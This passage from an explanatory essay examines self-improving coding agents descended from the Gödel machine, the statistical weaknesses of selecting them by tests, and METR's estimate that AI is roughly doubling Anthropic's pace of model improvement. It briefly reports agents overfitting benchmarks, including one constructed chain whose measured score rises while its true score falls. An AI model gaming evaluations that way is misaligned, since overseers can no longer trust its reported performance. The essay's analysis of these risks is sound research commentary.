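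More recent versions make larger gains. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes how agents produce modifications and compares the result with the Huxley machine, using the same starting agents and 200 tests. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley machine 73.3% and the Mendel machine 78.3%. On Polyglot, the scores were 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%. The Mendel runs took about 96 hours on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot. The Mendel machine had about one-seventh as many failures on Polyglot as the starting agent. Only about four tasks remain unsolved there, so the benchmark will soon be unable to measure further improvement.

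### Tests in place of proofs

Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, considers the original Gödel machine's reliance on proofs impractical and proposes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* to look for changes that improve performance in tests. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem covers only rewrites that follow a proof, so it does not apply to any of these descendants. The theorems about universal solvers do not apply either, because a language model may assign zero probability to the modification an agent needs.

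Tests allow an agent to adopt improvements that no proof supports, but their results can be wrong. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which follows the Darwin machine's test procedure, first gives each agent ten Polyglot tasks and continues testing those that solve more than 40%. An agent that solves half of such tasks in the long run has a 38% chance of failing this first test, and one that solves only 30% has a 15% chance of passing. Larger tests reduce these errors but require more computation.

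Running more tests on one kind of task also cannot show how an agent will do on other kinds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both human-designed and machine-designed agents may overfit to a benchmark. The chain that Moser and colleagues constructed is an extreme case of the same problem, since its measured score rises while its true score falls.

A theorem about the Huxley machine shows that a machine with access to the true value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine for an agent that has one life and must use resources for every step of its reasoning, and these assumptions remove both difficulties. The Huxley machine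 only estimates each clade's value, and the theorem does not establish how well it performs with estimates.

A fixed test also stops being useful once agents pass it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system from the University of Cambridge, addresses this by improving agents and their evaluators together. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), also from Cambridge, describes the work as preliminary and says longer searches will show how far it can scale.

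### AI's effect on the pace of AI research

AI companies also use AI to develop new models, including the weights that these coding agents leave alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the effect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

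The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the data included Anthropic's latest internal models.

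*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

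Readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In a document published in August, it had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document.

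Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger speedup in algorithmic progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats progress as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. At the rates given earlier, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined factor of 12. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, a factor of 144. If compute still grew only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 36-fold, which is 3.3 times as many doublings a year as before. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times.

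Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also exhausts the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that about ten times as much labour is now needed. Anthropic employees informally estimate twelve times.

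These numbers also suggest strongly diminishing returns. If Cotra's model is right, ten times as much research labour makes overall progress only twice as fast. But AI labour can keep growing much faster than a company can hire people, so diminishing returns need not stop the acceleration.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development in its October 2026 safety report for the model Gemini 4 Argon. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

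On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do much of this work without accelerating progress if it only offset the growing difficulty of research. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, and a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a detailed assessment.

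The METR and Google DeepMind findings don't contradict each other either, since they concern different companies. Google assessed itself, while METR is independent but relied on Anthropic for its data and could not publish much of it.

### Rates of gain and the distance to a limit

We can compare a rate of improvement with the limit in the constant-factor argument, though we can't infer from the rate alone how much improvement is left. A 400-bit seed program can double its speed relative to Levin search at most 400 times. A threefold gain each year is about 1.6 doublings, so 400 doublings would take about 250 years. At sixfold a year they would take about 155 years, and at the 36-fold rate that Cotra's model implies, about 77 years. An actual seed would be far longer than 400 bits, though it may also start well ahead of Levin search.

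Practical ceilings could be much closer, and current measurements would give little warning of them. In Ord's logistic model, a ceiling slows growth by 10% when efficiency reaches a tenth of it, and by 50% at half of it. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixfold a year, which is too wide a range to reveal a 10% slowdown. If efficiency would grow threefold a year without a ceiling, it takes only two years to rise from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it. At 36-fold a year, it takes about seven months. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a ceiling might not be noticeable until well into that year.

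Proven limits are rare, but matrix multiplication has one. Its exponent of 9/4 matches OpenAI's lower bound for arithmetic circuits, so no method of that kind can lower the exponent further. Any further gains must come from constants and from factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Nobody knows how large those gains could be, even for the routines Google already runs.
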